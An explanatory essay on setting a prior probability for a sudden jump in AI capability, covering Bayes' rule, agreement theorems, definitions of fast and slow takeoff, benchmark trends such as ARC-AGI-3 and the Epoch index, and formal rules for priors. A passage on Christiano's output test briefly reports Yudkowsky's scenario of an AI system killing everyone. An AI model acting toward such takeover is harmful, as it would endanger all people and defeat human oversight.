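# Setting a prior for a sudden jump in AI capability: formal rules, historical base rates and expert agreement

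## Why the starting probability matters when evidence is scarce

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. When evidence is scarce, the posterior stays near the prior, so two people with very different priors can study the same material with equal care and still disagree widely. If they had plenty of evidence, they would usually end up close together, and the choice of prior would make little difference.

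There is little direct evidence in advance about whether the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) will jump suddenly to a level many years ahead of its earlier trend. People who have to plan for such a jump must decide what to do before they know whether it will happen. With so little evidence to go on, much of their estimate depends on the probability they started with.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

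Bayes' rule states how evidence turns a prior into a posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

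posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann gives a sudden AI jump a probability of 1% and Bill gives it 30%. Both then learn something that is three times as probable if a jump is coming as it is otherwise. Ann's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of 2.9%. Bill's go from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%. If the evidence had been 1,000 times as probable instead of three, Ann would have ended at 91% and Bill at 99.8%.

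| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Ann | Bill | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| no evidence yet | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 56% | 53 |
| 15 | 13% | 87% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.98% | 1 |

Moderately strong evidence, which Ann and Bill read in the same way, leaves them further apart in percentage points than they were at the start. Stronger evidence then narrows the gap, but Bill's odds are still about 42 times Ann's in every row of the table. They seem to agree at the bottom only because percentages crowd together near 100. Ann would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 42 to reach the point where Bill began, and a ratio of 99 to reach even odds, which Bill reaches with a ratio of 2.3.

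Several weak findings can together provide strong evidence. Seven findings that each have a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of more than 2,000, provided they are independent given whether the claim is true. Two articles about the same experiment are not independent in this sense. The table also assumes that Ann and Bill agree on the ratio. If Ann thinks the new finding is equally probable with or without a jump, her ratio is 1 and she stays at 1%.

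### What makes a question hard to test

If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a thousand different days, we can check her forecasts by counting whether it rained on about 300 of them. We can't check a probability for a sudden AI jump this way, because the jump happens at most once and nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how often it comes. A jump would settle whether one was going to happen, but a year without one leaves open whether it will come later.

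Even a firm deadline would be of limited help in judging whose estimate was better. Suppose Ann gives her 1% and Bill his 30% as the probability of a jump before an agreed date. If the jump happens, the result favours Bill by a factor of 30. If it doesn't, the result favours Ann by a factor of only about 1.4, because she gave that outcome 99% and Bill gave it 70%. Both think no jump is more likely, so they both expect the outcome that provides less evidence.

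Before any jump happens, the rival views also predict much the same things. Suppose one theory gives a sudden jump a 5% chance each year, with ordinary progress until then, and a rival theory predicts only ordinary progress. A year of ordinary progress has a probability of 95% on the first theory and 100% on the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Over ten such years the ratio falls to about 0.6, which would lower a 30% starting probability for the jump theory to about 20%. Quiet years are even less informative if a jump can happen only after some threshold, such as AI systems that can do most of the work of designing their successors. Ordinary progress before the threshold is then equally probable on both theories, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the starting probability stays the same however many such years pass.

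A claim that is hard to test in this sense can still have some evidence bearing on it. For a sudden jump in AI capability, that evidence includes arguments about what causes AI progress and the record of other technologies. But people have to judge how strongly this evidence bears on AI, and the likelihood ratio they assign to it is open to dispute.

### The claim about priors and consensus

Neel Nanda described the problem in a comment on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. According to his forum profile, he leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of trained AI models. He was responding to an essay of 26 December 2020 that built on Vaden Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate present choices, and its critics had complained that it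 relies on invented probabilities.

Nanda made the remark in response to another commenter's appeal to Aumann's agreement theorem. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be the same, even if each person has seen different private information. (Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.) Nanda objected that people in the real world rarely share a prior. He said that "your prior bakes in a lot of your assumptions about the world", and he thought disputes over those assumptions were hard to resolve in any way that approaches objectivity. His example was whether AI will get much better very fast, which a person's prior can treat as likely or unlikely. He added that a study of sudden progress in other technologies, by the research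 group AI Impacts, can help people get closer to consensus, but that choosing a good prior remained "near impossible to be objective about".

The comment makes two claims that need to be examined separately. The first, about psychology and procedure, is that historical studies can bring people's numbers closer together. The second, about justification, is that little or nothing makes one starting number the correct one. Both could be true, because a group might converge on a number that is no better justified than the ones its members gave up.

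One response is to give no number, and ben_chugg took roughly that position on questions without data in *All of ben_chugg's Comments + Replies*. Nanda replied that someone with $1 million to give away makes a choice whatever they do, and that a grant towards preventing nuclear war is worth making if the chance of such a war is 1% but not if it is 10^-15. Ann and Bill face the same kind of choice. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would avert a loss of 100 if a jump came, which makes it worth buying at any probability above 5%. After the evidence with a ratio of 3, Ann's probability is 2.9% and she declines, while Bill's is 56% and he buys. They have seen the same facts and applied the same rule correctly, so their decisions differ only because their starting probabilities did.

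### What "objective" can mean

Whether a prior can be objective depends on the sense of the word, and people who argue about priors often slide between senses.

On the most demanding reading, the evidence determines a single prior that any rational person with that evidence would have to hold. If a sudden AI jump has such a prior, at least one of Ann and Bill is mistaken, even if nobody can show which. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever determines a single prior.

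A rule-determined prior has to meet a weaker requirement, which is that anyone who applied a stated procedure would get the same number. For example, the rule "give every possibility an equal share" puts the probability of a jump at 50% if the listed possibilities are a jump and no jump. Anyone can check that calculation, but it doesn't show that the rule suits the question or that the list of possibilities was the right one.

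In the everyday sense, a probability is objective if it matches observed frequencies. Masrani used this sense when he contrasted subjective probabilities with "objective ones, derived from data". An insurer's figure for the chance that a forty-year-old dies within a year is objective in this way because it is based on very large numbers of forty-year-olds. A count of sudden jumps in past technologies is also objective about those technologies, but it becomes a probability for AI only when somebody decides that AI belongs in the same group.

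A prior can fit one of the three senses without fitting the others. A fixed rule can yield numbers that match no frequency, and a forecaster with an excellent record may be unable to state any rule that she follows. Agreement doesn't establish any of the three. If ten specialists all say 10%, we can't tell from the number alone whether they worked separately through good evidence or learned the subject from the same teacher and read the same few essays. Ann and Bill could agree tomorrow by splitting the difference at 15.5%, having learned nothing about AI. And if the evidence determined a prior, it would still bind people who all rejected it.

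Agreement can still be a clue, because when people reach the same number independently, one possible explanation is that they all drew on evidence that supports it. The clue is stronger the more independently they worked, but independence is hard to establish in a small field whose members read one another's work.

### The merging of opinions

A mathematical result published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 seems to offer a firmer link between evidence and agreement. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized it as showing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data. Defenders of subjective probability have long relied on this result to answer the charge that priors are arbitrary. It complements Aumann's theorem, which covers people who share a prior but see different evidence,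 by covering people who start with different priors and see the same evidence.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, measures disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any single future event, however complicated. It runs from 0, for identical forecasts, to 1. The theorem applies when two people watch the same unending stream of data and each gives some probability to everything the other thinks possible. Each can then be certain in advance that the distance between them will shrink to zero. If Bill allows for everything Ann thinks possible but Ann does not allow for everything Bill thinks possible, only Ann has this guarantee.

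The proof uses the ratio of the probability one person had given to the record so far to the probability the other had given to it. This ratio moves in favour of whoever predicts better. Under the theorem's condition, it settles with probability one at a finite value above zero. At any moment, the distance between the two people's forecasts equals half the expected size of the ratio's remaining move, relative to its present value. Once the ratio has stopped moving, their forecasts therefore agree.

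If the condition about zeros fails, two people may never come to agree, however much evidence they see. QuantEcon gives the example of one person who is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another who is certain of 75%. Neither learns anything from the flips, so their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart forever, and the total variation distance stays at 1. The failure is easy to miss because both people think every finite run of heads and tails is possible. But each rules out the other's long-run frequency, so the condition has to hold for the endless sequence as a whole. In a dispute about AI, a person who is certain that technology never jumps would likewise learn nothing from the evidence.

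Two people's beliefs can also merge without approaching the truth. QuantEcon describes a person who is sure that one of two models generated all the data, when each observation actually comes from a mixture of the two. That person's belief settles on whichever model is closer to the mixture, and the forecasts stay wrong however much data arrives. Two people who shared this mistake and differed only in their initial weights on the models would end up agreeing completely on a wrong forecast.

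The larger problem for someone making a decision is that the theorem describes a limit without specifying how long it takes to approach it. QuantEcon's main simulation has a sceptic who begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and an optimist who begins at 89%, both watching a coin whose true rate is 65%. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this case, because both people gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, but the related Bernstein–von Mises theorem does.) The distance between their beliefs starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 flips. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many. Reaching 0.1 would take about 3,400 flips, and reaching 0.01 about 340,000.

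The sceptic's and optimist's beliefs converge even more slowly when the coin seldom lands heads. In 80 runs where QuantEcon drew the coin's rate of heads at random from the sceptic's prior, the average distance between their beliefs after 2,000 flips was 0.30. Convergence was slowest when heads came up less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist had given such low rates almost no probability, so needed to see a great many tails before taking them seriously. Sudden technological jumps may well be similarly rare.

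A new piece of evidence can also increase disagreement. In another of QuantEcon's examples, there are five possible states. One person gives each state 20%, while the other gives the first state 0%, the next three 20% each and the last 40%. The distance between their beliefs is 0.20. They then learn whether the true state is among the first two or the last three, which raises the expected distance to 0.23 or 0.30, depending on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. A second observation reveals the state and ends the disagreement, but in a dispute over AI that observation may be the jump itself.

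Total variation is a severe standard because it measures the worst disagreement over the whole future, so it would be unfair to rest the case on it alone. The sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point after 600 flips. This milder measure is closer to what a planner needs, and it gives some support to the hope that history can bring people's forecasts closer together. If each past technology counts as one flip, with heads for a sudden jump, the gap between the two forecasts for the next technology is 7/(n + 9) after n technologies, so 40 cases would reduce it from 78 percentage points to 14.

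More cases do not necessarily narrow the ratio between the forecasts, which depends only on how many jumps the two people have seen. With k jumps on record, the optimist's forecast is (8 + k)/(1 + k) times the sceptic's. If none of the 40 technologies had jumped, the sceptic would be at 2% and the optimist at 16%, on opposite sides of the 5% threshold at which the precaution becomes worth taking. Another thousand cases without a jump would leave the ratio at eight to one, while six jumps would bring it down to two to one. Even this narrowing depends on both people accepting that past technologies and AI are independent cases with the same chance of a jump.

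## Saying what would count as a sudden jump

Ann gave "a sudden jump in AI capability" a probability of 1% and Bill gave it 30%, but the phrase is loose enough that they may have had different events in mind. If Ann meant a century's worth of progress arriving at once and Bill meant a year in which the world economy doubles with little warning, their numbers are compatible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". Two readers who expect the same future could give very different probabilities that progress will "accelerate dramatically".

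### Four definitions

People who have tried to be more exact have chosen different things to track.

| Definition | What to track | When a jump has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead of trend | A measure of performance | A gain arrives 10 (or 100) years before the earlier trend would have reached it |
| World output | The size of the world economy | Output doubles in one year before it has completed a doubling in four |
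| Pace of technology | The rate of technological progress | The rate becomes more than ten times higher within five years |
| Time to react | Effects on people outside the field | The effects arrive faster than those people can respond |

In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts measures jumps in years ahead of trend. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the rating of the best chess program never gained more than ten years' progress at once between 1984 and 2018, but gained four years' progress at once in 2008. Chess therefore had no jumps at a ten-year threshold and one at a three-year threshold. Every 100-year jump is also a 10-year jump, so nobody can consistently give the larger one a higher probability, but the other definitions don't nest in this way.

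Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the world-output test to classify takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries, but it was often unclear when a takeoff would begin or end. Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

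Christiano gave fast takeoff in this sense a probability of about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme future expected by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI could go from modest effects to overwhelming power almost at once. Daniel Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff 70% in its intuitive sense and about 85% on Christiano's test. Changing the definition changed each man's estimate by at least ten percentage points, even though his evidence was the same.

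Christiano had meant the four-to-one ratio to exceed any historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent precedents in estimates of world output since prehistory. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. When another commenter pointed this out, Christiano accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures. The test is still usable, but his original justification for its threshold no longer holds.

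Surveys of AI researchers have used a tenfold increase in the pace of technological progress within five years as the threshold. The definition based on reaction time came from a commenter in an online discussion of technological history. He complained that anyone who searches enough archives can make any development look continuous, and proposed asking instead whether other large groups have time to decide how to respond. European shipbuilding improved gradually, for example, but the Aztecs encountered the results all at once. Similarly, engineers improved radar step by step during the Second World War, yet German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it.

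This last definition is the closest to what a planner needs to know, but whether a change counts as sudden depends on the planner. If an AI ability goes from negligible to dangerous in a year, the change is sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and gradual for a company that can change its procedures in a week. Past cases are also hard to count, because few records show how long each group needed to respond.

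### Jumps in level and changes in growth rate

A measure can leave its trend through a jump in level, where it rises abruptly and then continues at its old pace, or through a change in growth rate, where it starts rising faster and keeps doing so. Suppose a measure has gained one point a year for decades. If it gains 15 points in one year and then returns to its old pace, it stays 14 years ahead of its old trend. If it instead starts gaining two points a year and continues at that rate, no single year has an unusually large gain compared with the years around it, but after ten years the measure is ten years ahead.

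When progress runs at k times its old pace, the measure is (k − 1) × t years ahead of the old trend after t years. A tenfold increase in pace would put it ten years ahead after about 13 months and 100 years ahead after about 11 years. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on whether the researcher keeps comparing new results with the old trend or fits a new trend as they come in.

Christiano applies the distinction to AI that helps develop better AI. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that such systems would bring "a further increase in rate but not a discontinuity", because mediocre systems will come before good ones. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops aren't so gradual. He gives the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows without limit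 if it produces 1.001.

Even without such a threshold, Christiano's test and the survey definition can give opposite verdicts on one smooth path. Suppose the growth rate of world output rises by the same factor f every year. (Growth here is in logarithms, so that the growth of successive years adds up.) By the time output first doubles in a single year, the four years before it have together supplied this fraction of a doubling:

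1/f + 1/f² + 1/f³ + 1/f⁴

Takeoff is slow on Christiano's test if the sum is at least 1, which holds for any f up to about 1.93. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years. If its growth rate rose by 80% a year (f = 1.8), output would be doubling annually within five and a half years, and the takeoff would still count as slow. But after five years the growth rate would be 19 times its starting value, which is nearly twice the increase in the survey definition if technology sped up in step with output.

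### Why the measure matters

A test based on world output can also classify a gradual change in AI as sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose everything else stays at 100 units while AI output quadruples each year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 50 to 200 units, which takes the total from 150 to 300. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 0.2 units and the total was about 100, so the total had grown by only half. This is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, although AI output grew by the same factor every year.

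The test may also never give a result. Yudkowsky thinks that regulation could keep useful AI out of most of the economy and that growth could remain ordinary until an AI system kills everyone. If world output never doubles in a year, neither of Christiano's outcomes will have occurred. Anyone who gives slow takeoff 70% and fast takeoff 30% is assuming that a one-year doubling will come.

The dispute over GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was about a different pair of measures: perplexity and the tasks a model can do. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* records Matthew Barnett pointing out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have told from perplexity alone which tasks GPT-3 would be able to do,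 or at what score a model would stop being a toy and become useful.

Both could be right. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model must get every one right, and its error rate per step starts at 8% and halves each year. The chance of completing the task then rises from 0.02% to 1.7% after one year, 13% after two, 37% after three and 61% after four. Someone who follows the error rate sees steady improvement, while someone who needs the task done sees a useless system become usable in about two years.

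Yudkowsky called the appeal to perplexity a shell game, because the smooth trend had no known relation to the abilities people cared about. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about money earned, jobs done or any benchmark in use, and that his critics should name the measure they had in mind. That is a fair demand. Gwern showed that perplexity was a poor guide to usable skill, but to show that usable skill had jumped he needed an earlier trend to compare it with, and nobody had tracked one. The case for calling GPT-3 a jump is stronger if the measure is size, because it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest language model announced some four months earlier. That increase reflected a decision to spend more, which may or may not belong in a definition of a technological jump.

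### Why the trend matters

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European Go champion 5–0 in a match announced in January 2016. Yudkowsky thought the result was at least a decade ahead of trend. Christiano calculated that computer Go had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap between players) a year since 1980. DeepMind estimated that this version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, and one of those stones came from more computing power. That made AlphaGo's progress roughly in line with Christiano's trend.

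Its successor AlphaZero was harder to place. Christiano first put it five or six years ahead of trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, the rating scale used for chess, and found that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he settled on about ten. His estimate had moved from well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold to roughly at it, even though he was arguing in good faith about a game with numerical ratings. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the stone scale in hindsight because it made the past look predictable, though Christiano said his graph dated from 2014.

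The years used to fit the trend also matter. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs could use the speed to search deeper. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend as it stood in 2011, predicted superhuman Go in four years, and was off by only one year. Progress then slowed, and a forecaster repeating his exercise about a year before AlphaGo's victory would probably have given a later date and been more surprised. In the last weeks before the victory, Go programs were improving quickly again.

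### A model that jumped on one measure in 2026

The same problem arose with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That month, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The best AI system had scored 0.5% when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, launched it in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

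Astra was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining results from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend that Epoch AI has estimated at 14 to 15, so Astra was less than two months ahead. Epoch AI also found that the index had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which by the formula above puts Astra about two years ahead of the trend before that date. This two-year lead reflects a lasting change in growth rate, with no visible jump in level.

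Some of the apparent jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which runs every company's model the same way. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which lets a model use its maker's own tools for retaining earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making the same comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

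The same problem affects a newer score. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a November news report, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of 37 points over September if the score came from the Standard harness, but a tenth of a point if it came from the other harness.

Even the like-for-like scores look less abrupt when converted from percentages to odds of success. The record rose by about 30 percentage points in the four months to late July and by another 33 in the following six weeks, but the odds grew roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and the lowest is so near zero that a small error would change the result. But a percentage score rises slowly near 0 and 100 and faster in between, even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

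The index has the opposite weakness. It averages many abilities, so a jump in one important ability can barely change it. Neither measure supports a claim that Astra was ten years ahead of trend. ARC-AGI-3 was less than six months old, so it had no long trend to compare Astra with.

### What a usable definition contains

For Ann and Bill to both put a probability on a sudden jump, their definition has to name a measure, a model of the trend, a threshold and a date. For example, they could ask whether, before the end of 2030, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be at least 30 points above a straight line through the record scores of September 2024 to September 2026. They would also have to say what happens if Epoch AI revises the index or stops publishing it.

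Thirty points is about two years of progress at the recent rate. A ten-year threshold would be 140 to 150 points, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra. A threshold set in years therefore requires a much larger jump in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. The jump would also have to be larger if the trend were drawn as an upward curve through the same scores instead of a straight line.

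The example also counts a gradual rise as a sudden jump. If the index began rising twice as fast and continued at that rate, it would be 30 points ahead after about two years. Ann and Bill could exclude this case by requiring at least 20 of the points to come from a single model. If they are worried about having too little time to respond, they may prefer to keep counting the gradual rise.

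## Formal rules for choosing a prior

People who agree on exactly what counts as a sudden jump still need a starting probability. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing one when there is little or no evidence, but every rule requires inputs, and people can reasonably choose different inputs for a question like this.

### Equal shares

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference. If there are n possibilities and nothing favours one over another, each gets a probability of 1/n. The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended the rule with the example of a ball hidden under one of three cups. Swapping the labels on the cups doesn't change the problem, so it shouldn't change the probabilities, and that is possible only if each cup gets one-third.

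The rule gives a sudden jump a probability of 50% if Bill lists only "jump" and "no jump". If he replaces "jump" with three possible causes of one (new algorithms, new hardware and new money), the probability rises to 75%. Unlike with the cups, there is no symmetry that gives him a reason to prefer either list.

Choosing a prior is even harder for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose Ann and Bill know only that takeoff will last between 0.1 and 100 years, and they want to estimate the probability that it will last less than one year.

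| What gets equal weight | Chance of a takeoff under one year |
|---|---|
| Each year of duration | 0.9% |
| Each factor of ten in duration | 33% |
| Each unit of speed, in takeoffs per year | 90% |

If a takeoff lasts between 0.1 and 100 years, the probability that it takes less than a year depends on which quantity is given a uniform prior. A uniform prior over duration gives about 0.9%, because 0.9 of the 99.9 years in the range lie below one year. A uniform prior over the logarithm of duration gives one-third, because the range covers three factors of ten, one of which lies below a year. A uniform prior over speed gives about 90%, because speeds run from 0.01 to 10 takeoffs per year, and every speed above 1 means a takeoff of less than a year.

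Joseph Bertrand published the classic version of this problem in 1889. Someone draws a random chord across a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if she randomly picks the chord's two ends on the circumference, 1/2 if she randomly picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if she randomly picks its midpoint inside the circle. Jaynes thought 1/2 was the right answer. If she makes the chords by throwing long straws from too far away to aim, the probability shouldn't change when the circle is slightly larger or in a slightly different place, and only the method that gives 1/2 meets this condition.

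A similar argument favours 33% for takeoff, because equal weight per factor of ten is the only one of the three weightings that gives the same answer whether Ann thinks in durations or in speeds. But the argument doesn't determine the end points, and changing the shortest possible takeoff from 0.1 years to one day raises the 33% to 56%.

### An even spread as a reading of someone else's theory

A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten. A commenter who expected fast takeoff objected to using one as a neutral way to represent a theory that makes no prediction. He was discussing with Christiano, in an online exchange, how much economic impact AI would have before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He complained that Christiano had read his theory as an even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion,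 when it didn't address the question. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Nobody would infer from that law that the probability is spread evenly from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe.

The spread affects what counts as evidence. On a log-uniform prior over those six factors of ten, pre-AGI systems have a 67% chance of reaching $1 billion. If Christiano's theory makes that outcome certain, reaching it cuts the odds of fast takeoff by a third. The commenter replied that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and that tourists had used poor machine translation since the 1990s. Reasonable people on both sides had therefore always expected AI to pass $1 billion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

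Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier systems won't transform the world first. He asked where the commenter expected the impact of those systems to level off, and what principle would allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. The question is fair, because a claim about takeoff speed has some implications for earlier AI. But spreading probability evenly expresses a definite opinion about where that impact levels off, and the commenter didn't hold that opinion.

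### Maximum entropy and Jeffreys priors

The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes championed, extends the principle of indifference to cases where some facts are known. It selects the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the facts. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. If only the list of possibilities is known, the rule gives each one the same probability. If a die is known to have averaged 4.5 over many throws, instead of the 3.5 of a fair die, the rule gives 35% to a six and 5% to a one.

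Suppose Ann assumes that a takeoff lasts ten years on average, with no upper limit. The rule then gives an exponential distribution for its length, and the chance of a takeoff under one year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If she instead assumed an average speed of a tenth of a takeoff per year, the rule would give an exponential distribution for speed, and the same chance would be e^(−10), about 0.005%. A physicist can measure the average energy of a gas and use it as the known fact, but nobody has measured the average length or speed of a takeoff. For continuous quantities, the rule also depends on the scale used to measure how spread out a distribution is, so Ann still has to choose between years and factors of ten.

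Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that gives the same probabilities whichever scale is used for the unknown quantity. The density at each value is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data would distinguish that value from its neighbours. For an unknown yearly chance p of a jump and a fixed number of years of observation, the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest near 0 and 1.

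The user must supply a model of how the data arise, including the plan for collecting them. If Ann plans to stop watching at the first jump, Jeffreys's density becomes proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). The area under that curve is infinite, and it stays infinite however many years pass without a jump. The rule would therefore not give Ann a probability until the jump had happened, even though she would have seen the same 70 quiet years as someone who had planned to watch for 70 years.

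### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favors simpler hypotheses. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the observations. A program L bits long has a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior for a series of observations is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it.

We can't tell whether this favours Ann without adding up the weights of the programs on each side. A program for a steady trend is shorter than one for the same trend with a break at a stated date, so it gets more weight. But many programs produce a jump at some point, with different dates and sizes, and their weights add up.

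The result also depends on the programming language. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another, so the choice of language changes program lengths by a limited amount. That amount stops mattering after enough observations, but it can decide the answer to a single question with little data. Bill's odds are 42 times Ann's, a difference of 5.4 bits, which is less than one character of ordinary computer text. A translator can easily be thousands of bits long.

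Agreeing on a language wouldn't be enough either, because the prior is uncomputable. There is no general method for determining whether a program will eventually print the required output or run forever without printing it. Running more programs for longer can raise a lower bound on the sum, but there is no way to know how far that bound still is from the true value.

### Laplace's rule of succession

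Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule is much easier to use. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

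(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next trial succeeds as the observed frequency of success after adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. If none of the first n trials succeeded, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

Suppose each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed to produce a sudden jump in AI capability. If the count starts in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, there are 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of a jump in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If it starts in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the present boom, there are 14 failures and the chance is 10/25, or 40%. Both dates are defensible, and the choice depends on whether one sees AI research as a single enterprise or thinks that work on older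 methods reveals little about the current ones.

The result also depends on the claim that no jump has occurred. In his final estimate, Christiano put AlphaZero about ten years ahead of trend. Counting it as one jump since 1956 raises the probability of a jump in the next ten years from 12% to 23%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix Laplace's rule for the related question of when AGI will arrive. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much effort had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet.

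Laplace's rule gives such a person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure to the end of 2020. Davidson thought this too high because the rule puts the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so soon. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

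He therefore treated Laplace's rule as one member of a larger family with four adjustable inputs.

| Input | What it sets | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success at the first attempt | 1/2 | 1/300 per year |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Start of the count | When failures begin to matter | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) |
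| Trial | What one attempt consists of | A year | A mixture of three definitions |

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

After 64 years without success, the probability of success in the next year is 1/66 with Laplace's inputs and 1/364 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The number of trials needed for a first success follows a beta-geometric distribution, which describes repeated attempts with the same unknown chance of success. A beta distribution represents beliefs about that chance, and this family of curves includes both Laplace's flat prior and Jeffreys's. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, there is an even chance of succeeding within the first N − 1 trials.

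Davidson used reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved took a median of 75 years. That list omits failures, and after allowing for them he made a conservative estimate of 1/300 a year. Mathematicians settled notable conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year. Developments that transformed work and society were so rare that he put the first-trial probability below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. How closely each class resembles AGI is also a matter of judgement.

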